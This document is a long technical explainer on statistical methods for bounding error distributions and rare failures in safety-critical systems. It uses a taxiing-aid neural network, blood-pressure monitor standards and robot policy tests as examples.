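With the wider belief, the most likely value of p falls in the SIL 4 range, the median in the SIL 2 range and the mean in the SIL 1 range. Only the mean is the chance that the next demand fails, so an expert who reported the most likely value would make the system look about 400 times safer than the expert's own belief implies. (A lognormal distribution allows values above 1, which a probability cannot have. With σ = 2 these have a total probability of about 0.2 per cent, and moving them to 1 lowers the mean to about 0.020, still in the SIL 1 range.)

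Bloomfield and colleagues fix the most likely value, rather than the median, at 0.003 and widen the belief. The mean rises from 0.004 for their narrowest belief to 0.01 for their widest, which is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1. At that boundary, the expert is still about 67 per cent confident that the system meets SIL 2 or better. IEC 61508 requires only 70 per cent confidence in some kinds of evidence about hardware, so a system could satisfy that requirement with a mean only just inside SIL 2.

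They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a published nuclear case study. Three had strong doubts and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 per cent confident that it met SIL 2 or better, yet their judgments implied a failure probability of 0.01, again on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 1. Twelve people and one case are too few to show how experts judge in general, and Bloomfield and colleagues use the result mainly to support their choice of a lopsided distribution.

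Experts can rarely describe a complete distribution. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so assurance cases will continue to need expert judgment. An expert may be willing to say only that p is below some value y, with a remaining doubt x. The 2007 paper derives the worst mean that fits such a statement. It puts all of the confidence, 1 − x, exactly at y and all of the doubt at p = 1, where the system always fails. The mean is then

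$$(1-x)\,y+x=x+y-xy$$

Suppose that a system must fail on no more than one demand in a thousand, and an expert argues that p is below 0.0001, ten times better than required. The expert needs 99.91 per cent confidence in the argument for this formula to guarantee the requirement. If the requirement were one failure in 100,000 demands, the confidence would have to be above 99.999 per cent, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that any real expert would claim that much.

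The formula is so demanding because it assumes the worst possible value of p if the expert is wrong. If the expert could also rule out any p above 0.01, about 91 per cent confidence would meet the one-in-a-thousand requirement. Bloomfield and colleagues mention limits of this kind but consider them harder to defend. The expert would need evidence about how badly the system could fail if the main argument were wrong.

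### Variation between training runs

The network in the aircraft is one of many that the same training method could have produced. Training usually starts from random parameters and presents the data in a random order, so repeating it with a different random seed produces a slightly different network.

In machine learning theory, the "bias" for a given image often means the average error over many training runs, and the "variance" means how much the error differs between them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning in 2021. One of its objectives, as quoted by He and Schumann, is that an applicant should "estimate bias and variance" and provide evidence that the training process is reproducible. A table of one network's errors on test images cannot provide that evidence, however many images it covers, because it comes from a single training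 run.

In the following invented example, a developer trains the taxiing network five times and records the error on two images, in metres.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 1.3 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
| Worn centreline | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.57 |

On the image with a low sun, all five networks err to the right by about the same amount, so the fault probably lies in the training data or the design, and training again will not fix it. On the image with a worn centreline, the error depends mostly on chance. The developer could average the five networks' estimates, which would remove the error on the worn centreline but leave the 1.2-metre error under a low sun.

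If the developer installs only the network from run 1, the zero bias on the worn centreline doesn't help, because that network makes an error of −0.8 metres on that image every time. Bias and variance over training runs describe the training method, and a safety claim about the installed network must be based on that network's own errors. The variation between runs matters again when the developer retrains, because the old network's test results may not hold for the new one.

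Lehmann and Paromau (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, measured such variation in 42 experiments, most with about 1,000 training runs each, which took around 19,000 GPU hours in total. In each experiment they used seeds to vary one source of chance, such as the initial parameters or the division of data into training and test sets, and held the others fixed. They examined the distribution of a summary score, either the accuracy or the root-mean-square error, over the runs.

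One of their tasks was to recognise characters from the cartoon *The Simpsons*. The mean accuracy was 0.874 when chance affected only the automatic search for good training settings, and 0.872 when it affected only the random alterations made to the training images. But the runs varied more with the random alterations. By their estimate, the worst tenth of those runs fell below a cutoff between 0.860 and 0.868, compared with a cutoff between 0.870 and 0.873 for the search.

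Few developers can afford a thousand training runs. Lehmann and Paromau found that 10 to 25 are enough for useful estimates near the middle of the distribution, but estimates at the extremes need many more. For a 95 per cent confidence interval, their exact method requires at least 6 runs for the median, 29 for the level that the worst tenth of runs fall below, and 299 for the level that the worst hundredth fall below.

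Each score in these distributions already averages the errors on thousands of inputs. If every training run produced a network with the same root-mean-square error as component B, the scores would have no spread, but each network would still make an error of more than 2 metres on about 0.6 per cent of images. When the seed changes how the data are divided into training and test sets, the spread reflects both the training method and the chance selection of test inputs.

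### The limits for blood-pressure monitors

ISO 81060-2, the international standard for clinical tests of automatic blood-pressure monitors, uses a mean and a standard deviation to decide whether a device passes. The Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces it in *Non-invasive Sphygmomanometers Part 2 Clinical Investigation of Intermittent Automated Measurement Type* (2021). The main test compares the monitor's readings with those of trained observers using a stethoscope, with at least 255 pairs of readings from at least 85 people. The mean difference must be within ±5.0 millimetres of mercury (mmHg), and the standard deviation must be no more than 8.0 mmHg. Both limits apply separately to the systolic pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, and the diastolic pressure.

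The limits permit quite large errors. If a monitor were exactly at both limits and its errors were normal, about 30 per cent of its readings would be wrong by more than 10 mmHg and about 3 per cent by more than 20 mmHg. If the errors were not normal, Cantelli's inequality would allow up to 22 per cent of readings to be at least 20 mmHg too high. The standard does not limit the largest single error, and it bases the number of participants on the statistics of a normal distribution.

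A further criterion applies to each person's average error, usually over three readings. The standard deviation of these averages must be no more than 6.95 mmHg if the monitor's mean error is zero, or 4.79 mmHg if the mean error is 5 mmHg. If the averages are normally distributed, a monitor at either limit has about 85 per cent of people within 10 mmHg of the reference. With other distributions, nearly half of the people could have an average error of 10 mmHg or more even when these limits are met.

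The two criteria together also limit how much of the error is specific to each person. A monitor with no overall bias, at the limit of both, has a variance of 8.0² = 64 for single readings and 6.95² = 48.3 for averages of three. If the errors in repeated readings are independent, averaging three of them divides the variance within each person by three and leaves the variance between people unchanged. The law of total variance then gives a variance of about 24 within a person and 40 between people. Averaging many home readings reduces only the variance within a person. The differences between people have a standard deviation of about 6.4 mmHg and remain as a constant bias for each user.

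When the observers and the monitor take turns on the same arm, some of the spread comes from changes in the person's blood pressure between readings. The committees behind the standard estimated this effect by treating some of the observers' own readings as if a monitor had produced them. In 234 comparisons, the systolic "errors" had a mean of −0.1 mmHg and a standard deviation of 4.7 mmHg, so even a monitor as good as the observers would produce about a third of the permitted variance.

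The rules for pregnant patients have the same pooling problem as the fog example. If a monitor has already passed the main test, the manufacturer must test it on at least 45 more people in three equal groups, with normal blood pressure, high blood pressure and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The Bureau of Indian Standards text pools the three groups and applies only the limits of 5 mmHg for the mean error and 8 mmHg for the standard deviation. Suppose a monitor has no bias in two groups but reads 12 mmHg too low in pre-eclampsia, with a standard deviation of 5 mmHg in every group. The pooled errors have a mean of −4 mmHg and a standard deviation of about 7.5 mmHg, so the monitor passes. For a patient with pre-eclampsia and a systolic pressure of 150 mmHg, it would read 138 on average, which is below the standard's threshold of 140 for high blood pressure.

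Developers have applied the same limits to cuffless devices, which estimate blood pressure from other signals after calibration on each patient. *Accuracy of non-invasive cuffless blood pressure in the intensive care unit* reports that both models it tested met the limits, with mean errors close to zero, but warns against calling such devices accurate on this basis, because the limits are intended for cuff measurements on seated people at rest. A newer protocol for cuffless devices also tests whether they stay accurate when the pressure changes. Suppose patients' pressures varied around their calibration values with a mean change of zero and a standard deviation of 6 mmHg. A device that repeated each patient's calibration value would meet the limits of 5 mmHg for the mean error and 8 mmHg for the standard deviation without ever detecting a change.

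## How is the distribution estimated from test data?

A tester has only a list of errors and must infer the distribution from it. Some methods need far fewer assumptions than others, but nearly all require the errors to be independent random draws from a single population. Errors on images from a moving aircraft often don't meet this requirement, and the tested population may also differ from the one in real use.

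### The empirical distribution and its band

The simplest estimate of the cumulative distribution function F(x) is the fraction of test errors that are at most x. This empirical distribution function, Fₙ(x), is a step function that rises by 1/n at each of the n errors.

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far the staircase is likely to be from the true function. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025), which uses the inequality to bound quantiles and tail averages, gives a form equivalent to

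$$P\Big(\sup_x|F_n(x)-F(x)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With 10,000 independent errors, ε is 0.0136, so the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that F is within ±0.0136 of the staircase at every x at once. With the ten errors listed earlier, ε is 0.43, and the tester can say only that F(0.3) lies between 0.27 and 1. Halving the width of the band requires four times as many errors.

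The inequality holds for any shape of distribution. When F is continuous, this can be shown by replacing each error e with F(e), a number between 0 and 1. These numbers are uniformly distributed whatever the shape of F, because the chance that F(e) is at most 0.3, for example, is 0.3. The replacement keeps the errors in the same order and does not change the largest gap between the staircase and the true function. The gap therefore has the same probability distribution for component A, component B and any other component whose errors have a continuous distribution.

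The band has the same width everywhere, so it is too wide for rare errors. Suppose B's error exceeds 2 metres on 62 of 10,000 images. A tester who needs only an upper bound can use the one-sided version of the inequality, with ε = √(ln 20 / 2n) = 0.0122, and claim that at most 0.62 + 1.22 = 1.84 per cent of errors exceed 2 metres. The binomial calculation gave 0.77 per cent. If no error had exceeded 2 metres, the inequality would give 1.22 per cent and the binomial calculation 0.03 per cent. With the band, however, the tester can choose the error limit after seeing the errors.

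### Tolerance limits from the largest errors

A tolerance limit is a value chosen so that, with a stated confidence, at least a stated share of the population falls at or below it. A tester can read one directly from a sorted list of absolute errors.

Suppose the tester claims that at least 95 per cent of all absolute errors are no larger than the largest of n test errors. Let q be the 0.95 quantile of the absolute error. The claim is false only if every test error is below q. Each test error has at most a 0.95 chance of being below q, so the chance of a false claim is at most 0.95ⁿ. This bound is 0.051 for 58 test errors and 0.048 for 59, so 95 per cent confidence requires at least 59.

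To cover 99.9 per cent of the population, the tester needs 0.999ⁿ to be at most 0.05:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999}=2994.2$$

So the answer is 2,995 errors. The same calculation gives 29 for 90 per cent and 299 for 99 per cent, which are the numbers of training runs that Lehmann and Paromau's exact method requires.

One faulty measurement can ruin a limit that depends on the largest error. A tester can use the second largest instead, but then needs 93 errors rather than 59 to make the same claim. With 59, the second largest would give only about 80 per cent confidence. The tester must choose before the test, because dropping the largest error after seeing the results invalidates the stated confidence.

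With 10,000 errors, the 84th largest is an upper limit for 99 per cent of the population at 95 per cent confidence. For component B it would typically be about 1.05 metres, fairly close to the true 0.99 quantile of 0.93 metres. The DKW band gives no upper limit for this quantile, because 0.99 + 0.0122 is greater than 1.

A tolerance limit contains no information about the errors beyond it. A tester who ran B on 59 images would have a 69 per cent chance of seeing no error above 2 metres, and the largest error would typically be about 0.9 metres. The tester could correctly claim that 95 per cent of errors are within 0.9 metres without discovering the effect of glare.

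### The bootstrap

A tester can use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in a score such as the root-mean-square error. The tester treats the n observed errors as the whole population, draws n errors from them with replacement, and recalculates the score. The tester repeats these steps thousands of times. The spread of the resulting scores estimates how much the score would vary between real samples.

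*Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) uses this method to test robot policies, which are learned programs that choose a robot's actions. It draws 10,000 resamples from the recorded successes and failures and reports the success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the resampled rates.

The resulting interval is only approximately right, and it can be poor when a few errors dominate the score. The ten errors have a root-mean-square error of 0.5 metres, most of it due to image 7, so the bootstrap distribution mainly reflects how many times the tester happens to draw that image. About 35 per cent of resamples leave it out and give roughly 0.3 metres, 39 per cent include it once and give about 0.5 metres, and 19 per cent include it twice and give about 0.64 metres.

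The bootstrap fails for errors that are absent from the sample. If none of 10,000 errors exceeds 2 metres, no resample can contain such an error, so both endpoints of the bootstrap interval for the probability of exceeding 2 metres are zero.

For a success rate p measured over n trials, the bootstrap standard deviation is close to √(p(1 − p)/n). *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark for robot policies, gives margins that agree with this formula. After 10 trials, the 95 per cent margin is about ±30 percentage points near a success rate of 50 per cent and ±19 near 90 per cent. The second interval would extend to 109 per cent, a sign that the approximation is unreliable with so few trials. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials to draw conclusions about a single task, which reduces the margins to about ±10 and ±6 points.

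### Kernel density estimates

Asaadi and colleagues propose a density as the assurance measure for accuracy, but a staircase has no useful slope from which to calculate one. A kernel density estimate smooths the data by placing a small curve, usually a normal density, on each error and averaging the curves:

$$\hat p(x)=\frac{1}{nh}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\left(\frac{x-e_i}{h}\right)$$

K is the shape of the curve, and h, the bandwidth, is its width. The tester does not have to choose a family of distributions, but must assume that the density is smooth and choose h. If h is too small, the estimate has a separate peak for each error, and if h is too large, the estimate is too wide and hides real peaks. With normal curves, smoothing adds h² to the variance, so a bandwidth of 0.4 metres would double the variance, from 0.16 square metres for the ten errors to 0.32 for the estimate.

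If h shrinks at a suitable rate as the sample grows, the estimate approaches the true density. A finite sample gives no guarantee of accuracy without further assumptions about smoothness. Beyond the largest observed error, the estimate depends almost entirely on the shape of K. For the ten errors, a bandwidth of 0.2 metres puts the probability of an error above +2 metres at 0.002 per cent, while a bandwidth of 0.4 metres puts it at 0.4 per cent, about 170 times as high.

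### Fitted distributions and Bayesian updating

A tester can also assume that the errors come from a particular family of distributions, such as the normal, and estimate its parameters. In the Bayesian version, which Asaadi and colleagues describe, the tester starts with a prior distribution for the parameters, multiplies it by the likelihood (how probable the observed errors are for each possible value of the parameters) and rescales the result so that the probabilities total 1. This posterior distribution describes the likely parameter values and the remaining uncertainty about them. Asaadi and colleagues chose a non-parametric method instead, which predicts the error on each image.

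Suppose the tester assumes that the network's errors are normal with a known standard deviation of 0.4 metres, and that before the test the bias is believed to be around zero, give or take 0.2 metres. The ten errors have a mean of 0.3 metres. For normal distributions, the reciprocals of the variances add. The prior contributes 1/0.2² = 25 and the data contribute 10/0.4² = 62.5, so the posterior mean of the bias is

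$$\frac{25\times0+62.5\times0.3}{25+62.5}=0.21\text{ metres}$$

and its standard deviation is 1/√87.5 = 0.11 metres. The predicted probability that the next error is above +2 metres is about 8 in a million. Ten images cannot justify such a small figure, which comes almost entirely from the assumption that the errors are normal. More data would not correct a wrong assumption. With 10,000 of B's errors, the posterior would be very narrow but centred on the misleading normal fit described earlier.

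A mixture of two normal distributions would describe B correctly. Software usually fits one by repeatedly calculating how likely each error is to belong to each part, then re-estimating the parts using those probabilities as weights. With B's true parameters, an error of 1 metre has a 16 per cent chance of coming from the wide part, and an error of 1.5 metres has a 99.5 per cent chance. But a sample of 100 images has a 37 per cent chance of containing no errors from the wide part, which leaves no data for estimating it. The fit can also fail by shrinking one part onto a single error, where its density can grow without limit, unless a prior rules out very small widths. For the far tail, engineers often fit a curve to the largest errors alone or use a deliberately pessimistic overbound.

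Bayesian updating needs no assumption about the shape of the error distribution if the tester records only whether each error stays within a limit. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) applies this approach to robot policies. With s successes in n trials and a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely, the posterior is a beta distribution, Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1). Nine of the ten errors are within 1 metre, so the posterior is Beta(10, 2), which gives a 95 per cent probability that at least 64 per cent of all errors are within 1 metre. The classical calculation gave about 60 per cent. *Memory Without Curation* also pools trials from different tasks, and notes that the pooled posterior describes uncertainty about the overall success rate, not the variation between tasks.

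### Quantile Risk Control and its successors

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounds the whole distribution of a loss and then derives bounds on many summary scores from it. A loss is a number that is larger for worse outputs, such as the absolute error of the taxiing network. If G is a lower bound on the true distribution function F, each quantile of the loss is no larger than the same quantile of G. So any weighted average of the quantiles, such as the mean loss or the mean of the worst tenth of losses, is no larger than the value calculated from G.

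To get a good bound in the tail, Snell and colleagues use a band whose width varies. The value of F at the i-th smallest of n losses follows a Beta(i, n − i + 1) distribution, which varies much less at the ends than in the middle. With 500 losses, its standard deviation is about 0.022 at the median and 0.002 at the largest loss. The Berk-Jones method therefore gives each of the n points its own margin, with the same small chance of error at each point, so that all the margins hold at once with the stated confidence.

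One test of the bounds used a network that lists the objects in photographs. Each of 1,000 trials used 500 photographs to choose one of 500 settings for the network and to calculate bounds at 95 per cent confidence, then measured the loss on 1,500 other photographs. The loss ranged from 0 to 1.

| Score | Constant-width band | Berk-Jones | Tightest bound for that score | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
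| Mean | 0.142 | 0.088 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| 0.9 quantile | 0.287 | 0.179 | 0.166 | 0.13 to 0.15 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 0.971 | 0.453 | 0.419 | 0.21 to 0.23 |

The bound of 0.971 is nearly useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. Snell and colleagues chose among 500 settings, so they divided the permitted 5 per cent chance of error by 500. The one-sided margin for 500 losses is then about 0.096, so up to 9.6 per cent of all losses could equal 1, which is nearly all of the worst tenth. Berk-Jones does much better here, but its bound of 0.088 for the mean is much looser than the 0.055 from a method designed for the mean alone.

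*Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies the same bounds to the choice of prompts for language models. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) obtained much tighter results by bounding one chosen score directly. Its guarantee covers the score on the next m inputs. The n test losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 intervals. If all the losses are independent draws from the same distribution, every combination of how many of the m future losses fall in each interval is equally likely. With two test losses and two future ones there are six combinations, so the chance that both future losses exceed both test losses is one in six. The method counts each future loss as the upper end of its interval, calculates the score for every combination (or a random selection of them), and sets the bound at a level that the score stays within in the required share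 of cases.

In experiments with 200 test losses and 500 future ones, Shi and colleagues aimed to keep the mean of the worst fifth of losses at or below 0.4 with 90 per cent confidence. On photographs from the same collection that Snell and colleagues used, the older Berk-Jones method met the target in all 1,000 trials but was very cautious: its results were on average 0.325 from the target. The new method met the target in 95.9 per cent of trials, with an average distance of 0.082. A 2025 method, whose guarantee holds only as the sample grows without limit, met it in 84 per cent of trials, below the promised 90 per cent.

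Bounds on the mean loss or on the average of the worst losses also require a maximum possible loss, because otherwise a few unseen errors could be arbitrarily large. For the taxiing aid, an engineer could set this maximum by limiting the network's estimates to the width of the runway.

### Robot policies with few tests

Tests on physical robots are slow, and studies often use fewer than 50 trials. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) bounds the whole distribution of a policy's performance from such small samples. It replaces the DKW inequality with the exact distribution of the largest one-sided gap between the empirical distribution function and the true one. At 95 per cent confidence, this reduces the margin from 0.387 to 0.369 for 10 trials and from 0.194 to 0.189 for 40, a modest gain that requires only extra computing time.

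They checked the method on five simulated tasks after changing the colours of objects or backgrounds. For each task, they estimated the true distribution from 1,000 trials and calculated 100 separate bounds, each from 40 trials. The bounds held 91 to 97 per cent of the time, which is consistent with the intended 95 per cent given only 100 repetitions. About half the time, the unadjusted staircase was too optimistic.

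A physical robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup into a sink succeeded in 38 of 50 trials when the other objects on the table were not red, but in only 4 of 50 when one of them was red. The lower bounds on the success rate were 64.1 and 3.5 per cent, respectively. Each bound holds only for the setting in which the trials took place.

Several later studies focus on the mean to reduce the number of tests needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) supplements a few real trials with many simulated ones. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process*, combine simulators with confidence statements that stay valid no matter when the tester stops. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compares policies on a graded measure of success and ends the trials once there is enough evidence. Ordinary bounds don't allow the stopping point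 to depend on the results, and Vincent and colleagues warn against continuing a test until enough trials have gone well.

### Why video frames are not independent tests

When an aircraft rolls at 5 metres per second and its camera takes 30 images per second, the aircraft moves about 17 centimetres between images. Neighbouring images are nearly identical, so the network's errors on them are similar.

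In a simple model called first-order autocorrelation, the correlation between errors k frames apart is ρᵏ. If σ² is the variance of one error, the variance of the mean of n errors is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+2\rho+2\rho^2+\cdots\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

For ρ = 0.95, the last factor is 1.95 / 0.05 = 39. Ten thousand frames therefore give about as much information on the mean as 10,000 / 39 = 256 independent frames, their effective sample size. If the standard deviation of the error is 0.4 metres, the standard error of the mean is 0.025 metres, instead of the 0.004 metres it would be if all the frames were independent. The effective sample size for an exceedance probability can be quite different, because large errors may come in longer or shorter bursts than ordinary ones.

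Some conditions, such as the weather or the state of the paint, last for a whole taxi run, so errors from the same run can be correlated. Suppose a tester records 10 runs of 1,000 frames each, and any two errors from the same run have a correlation of 0.2. The effective sample size for the mean is then 10,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.2), or about 50. Longer runs would barely increase it, so the tester needs more runs.

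*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles a similar problem by first bounding a policy's performance on each sampled task from repeated trials, then using those bounds to make a claim about an unseen task. For the taxiing aid, a tester can treat each run as one test. After 59 independent runs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of all such runs have no absolute error larger than the largest one observed. This holds however strongly the frames within a run are correlated. In a bootstrap, the tester can also resample whole runs instead of single frames.

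### Errors in the reference values

On a real runway there is no simulator to supply the true position, so the tester needs a reference instrument, which has errors of its own. The measured error is

$$\text{estimate}-\text{reference}=(\text{estimate}-\text{true})-(\text{reference}-\text{true})$$

A reference biased by 0.2 metres to the right makes the network appear biased by an extra 0.2 metres to the left. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so a network whose error has a standard deviation of 0.4 metres appears to have one of 0.5 metres when measured against a satellite receiver with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. A tester who knows the receiver's variance can subtract it, but this corrects only the variance, not the rest of the distribution.

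Rare errors are harder to handle. If the reference is badly wrong on one image in a thousand, it can produce about 16 times as many apparent errors above 2 metres as component A makes. The tester can check each large measured error by hand, but this removes only false alarms. Errors that the network and the reference share are more dangerous because they don't appear in the data. If the people who label the images mistake an old painted line for the centreline, and the network has learned to do the same, the measured error is near zero when the true error may be several metres.

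### Repeated use of a test set

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a network on 1,000 images, counts any error above 1 metre as a failure, and keeps the version with the fewest failures. Every version has a true failure rate of 1 per cent. If the versions fail independently of one another, there is a 44 per cent chance that the best one has four failures or fewer. The usual 95 per cent upper confidence limit for four failures is 0.91 per cent, so the developer would claim a failure rate below the true one. With a single version, the chance of such a false claim is about 3 per cent.

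The developer can allow for the selection by dividing the permitted chance of error by 20, as Snell and colleagues did with their 500 settings. The upper limit for four failures then rises to about 1.4 per cent. If the versions fail on many of the same images, this correction is stricter than necessary. The correction isn't enough if the developer studies the failures and changes the network to fix them, because the test images have then effectively become training data. The simplest remedy is to keep a separate test set and use it once, on the final version.

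### Assumptions and guarantees

All of these methods require independent draws from the population that the claim covers, or independent runs if the tester treats each run as one test. The table lists each method's other requirements.

| Method | Further assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution with DKW band | None | The whole distribution function lies within the band, at the stated confidence |
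| Exact one-sided band (Vincent and colleagues) | None | The whole distribution function lies on the safe side of the bound, at the stated confidence |
| Tolerance limit | Tester chooses the rank of the error before the test | At least the stated share of errors lies within the limit, at the stated confidence |
| Quantile Risk Control | A largest possible loss, for means and tail averages | Bounds on many scores hold together, at the stated confidence |
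| Occupancy method (Shi and colleagues) | Tester chooses the score before the test; a largest possible loss | The score on the next m inputs stays within the bound, at the stated confidence |
| Bootstrap | Sample large enough to represent everything that affects the score | Approximate interval for the score |
| Kernel density estimate | Smooth density and a suitable bandwidth | The estimate approaches the true density as the sample grows |
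| Fitted distribution or mixture with Bayesian updating | The true distribution belongs to the chosen family; a reasonable prior | A probability for any property of the distribution, valid only if the assumptions are |

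## What can be claimed about large errors too rare to appear in tests?

If none of 10,000 test errors exceeds 2 metres, the only direct evidence about errors that large is the number of tests without one. Any claim stronger than that number supports needs assumptions about the shape of the distribution's tail or about what causes large errors.

### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that an error exceeds the limit. The chance that n independent tests all stay within the limit is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

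$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}=\frac{2.996}{n}$$

Engineers round this to 3/n and call it the rule of three. To claim a probability below one in a million, the tester needs about 3 million tests with no error over the limit. If one error exceeds the limit, the tester needs about 4.7 million tests.

A component that only just meets the requirement will probably not pass. If its true probability of an exceedance is exactly one in a million, 3 million tests have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one. For a 90 per cent chance of no exceedances, the true probability must be about 28 times lower than one in a million.

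A camera that takes 30 images per second records 3 million images in 28 hours, but neighbouring images are not independent tests. If the tester instead counts each five-minute taxi run as one test, 3 million tests take more than 28 years of continuous taxiing.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

Aviation targets are much stricter than one in a million. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how much testing they would require. If a program receives K inputs per hour and fails on each with the same small probability p, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

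$$1-(1-p)^{Kt}\approx 1-e^{-Kpt}$$

Their example is a flight-control program that receives 10 inputs per second and must have at most a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. It handles 360,000 inputs per mission, so p, the probability of failure per input, must be no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. A program at that limit would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies being tested simultaneously, the expected wait for the first failure is 114 years.

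Developers usually fix faults as they find them, so Butler and Finelli also asked whether the trend in reliability could replace some of the testing. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fault was removed to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued perfectly, the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

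The amount of testing needed depends heavily on how often the system receives an input. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can run it on a new input every tenth of a second, it would need only about 1.3 years of testing. A taxiing network handles many images per second, so the amount of testing it needs is much closer to what the flight-control program needs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, likewise found no way to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for complex software before it enters service. They don't regard such targets as unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. Testing also gives diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures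 tend to be found early. After 40 failures of one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated average time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

Later work supports this view. Bishop notes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that the bounds from prior testing are not low enough for avionics. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

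In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence, and cheap computing has changed it. A developer can now run millions of simulated tests, but the main doubt then is whether the test equipment and the method of checking the answers are correct.

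For the taxiing network, the same doubt applies to the simulator. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the simulator omits a kind of glare, and that this glare would cause a dangerous error on one in 1,000 real images. This doubt alone adds one in a million to the probability of a dangerous error on each real image, and testing on more simulated images would not reduce it.

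Some engineers think it pointless to demand probabilities for design faults. Others defend certifying systems without a demonstration of reliability because such a demonstration is impossible. Littlewood and Strigini reject both positions, because the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone puts a number on it. They prefer an honest statement of limited confidence, which might lead a regulator to refuse the system or openly accept a higher risk at first. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare as "so often wrong".

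### Extrapolating from the largest errors

Counting only how many errors exceed a limit discards information about their size. With a 3-metre limit, errors of 0.1 and 2.9 metres both pass. A tester could instead measure how quickly errors become rarer between 1 and 2 metres and try to extend that trend to 3 metres.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare large values, offers the peaks-over-threshold method. The tester chooses a threshold u, keeps only the absolute errors above it and subtracts u from each. The tester then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for most common distributions, the excesses approach this form as the threshold rises. If a proportion ζ of all errors exceed u, the probability of exceeding a larger limit x is

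$$P(|e|>x)=\zeta\left(1+\xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ sets how slowly the tail declines. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes ζe^(−(x−u)/σ), an exponential decline. A positive ξ gives a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means that no error can exceed u − σ/ξ.

If 1 per cent of a network's errors exceed 1 metre and the excesses have a scale of 0.2 metres, a 3-metre error has an excess of 2 metres, or 10 times the scale. With a shape of 0, the proportion of errors above 3 metres is 0.01 × e⁻¹⁰, or 4.5 in 10 million. With a shape of 0.2, it is 0.01 × 3⁻⁵, or 4.1 in 100,000, which is about 90 times as high.

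| Shape ξ | Errors above 2 m, per million images | Errors above 3 m, per million images |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 9.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 67 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 173 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 313 | 41 |
| 0.3 | 472 | 98 |

A test on 10,000 images would give about 100 errors above 1 metre. About 8 of them would be above 1.5 metres if the shape parameter were 0, and about 13 if it were 0.2. The expected numbers above 2 metres are 0.7 and 3, respectively. Chance can easily produce differences of this size.

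The usual estimate of the shape ξ from k exceedances has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k, which is 0.11 for 100 exceedances and a shape of 0.1. If the estimate is 0.1, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.32, which is wider than the range in the table. Across that interval, the estimated number of errors above 3 metres ranges from zero to about 100 per million, even if the scale is known exactly. With no errors above 3 metres in the test, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 300 per million without assuming anything about the tail.

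The tester must also choose the threshold. A higher threshold makes the generalised Pareto form more accurate but leaves fewer errors to fit.

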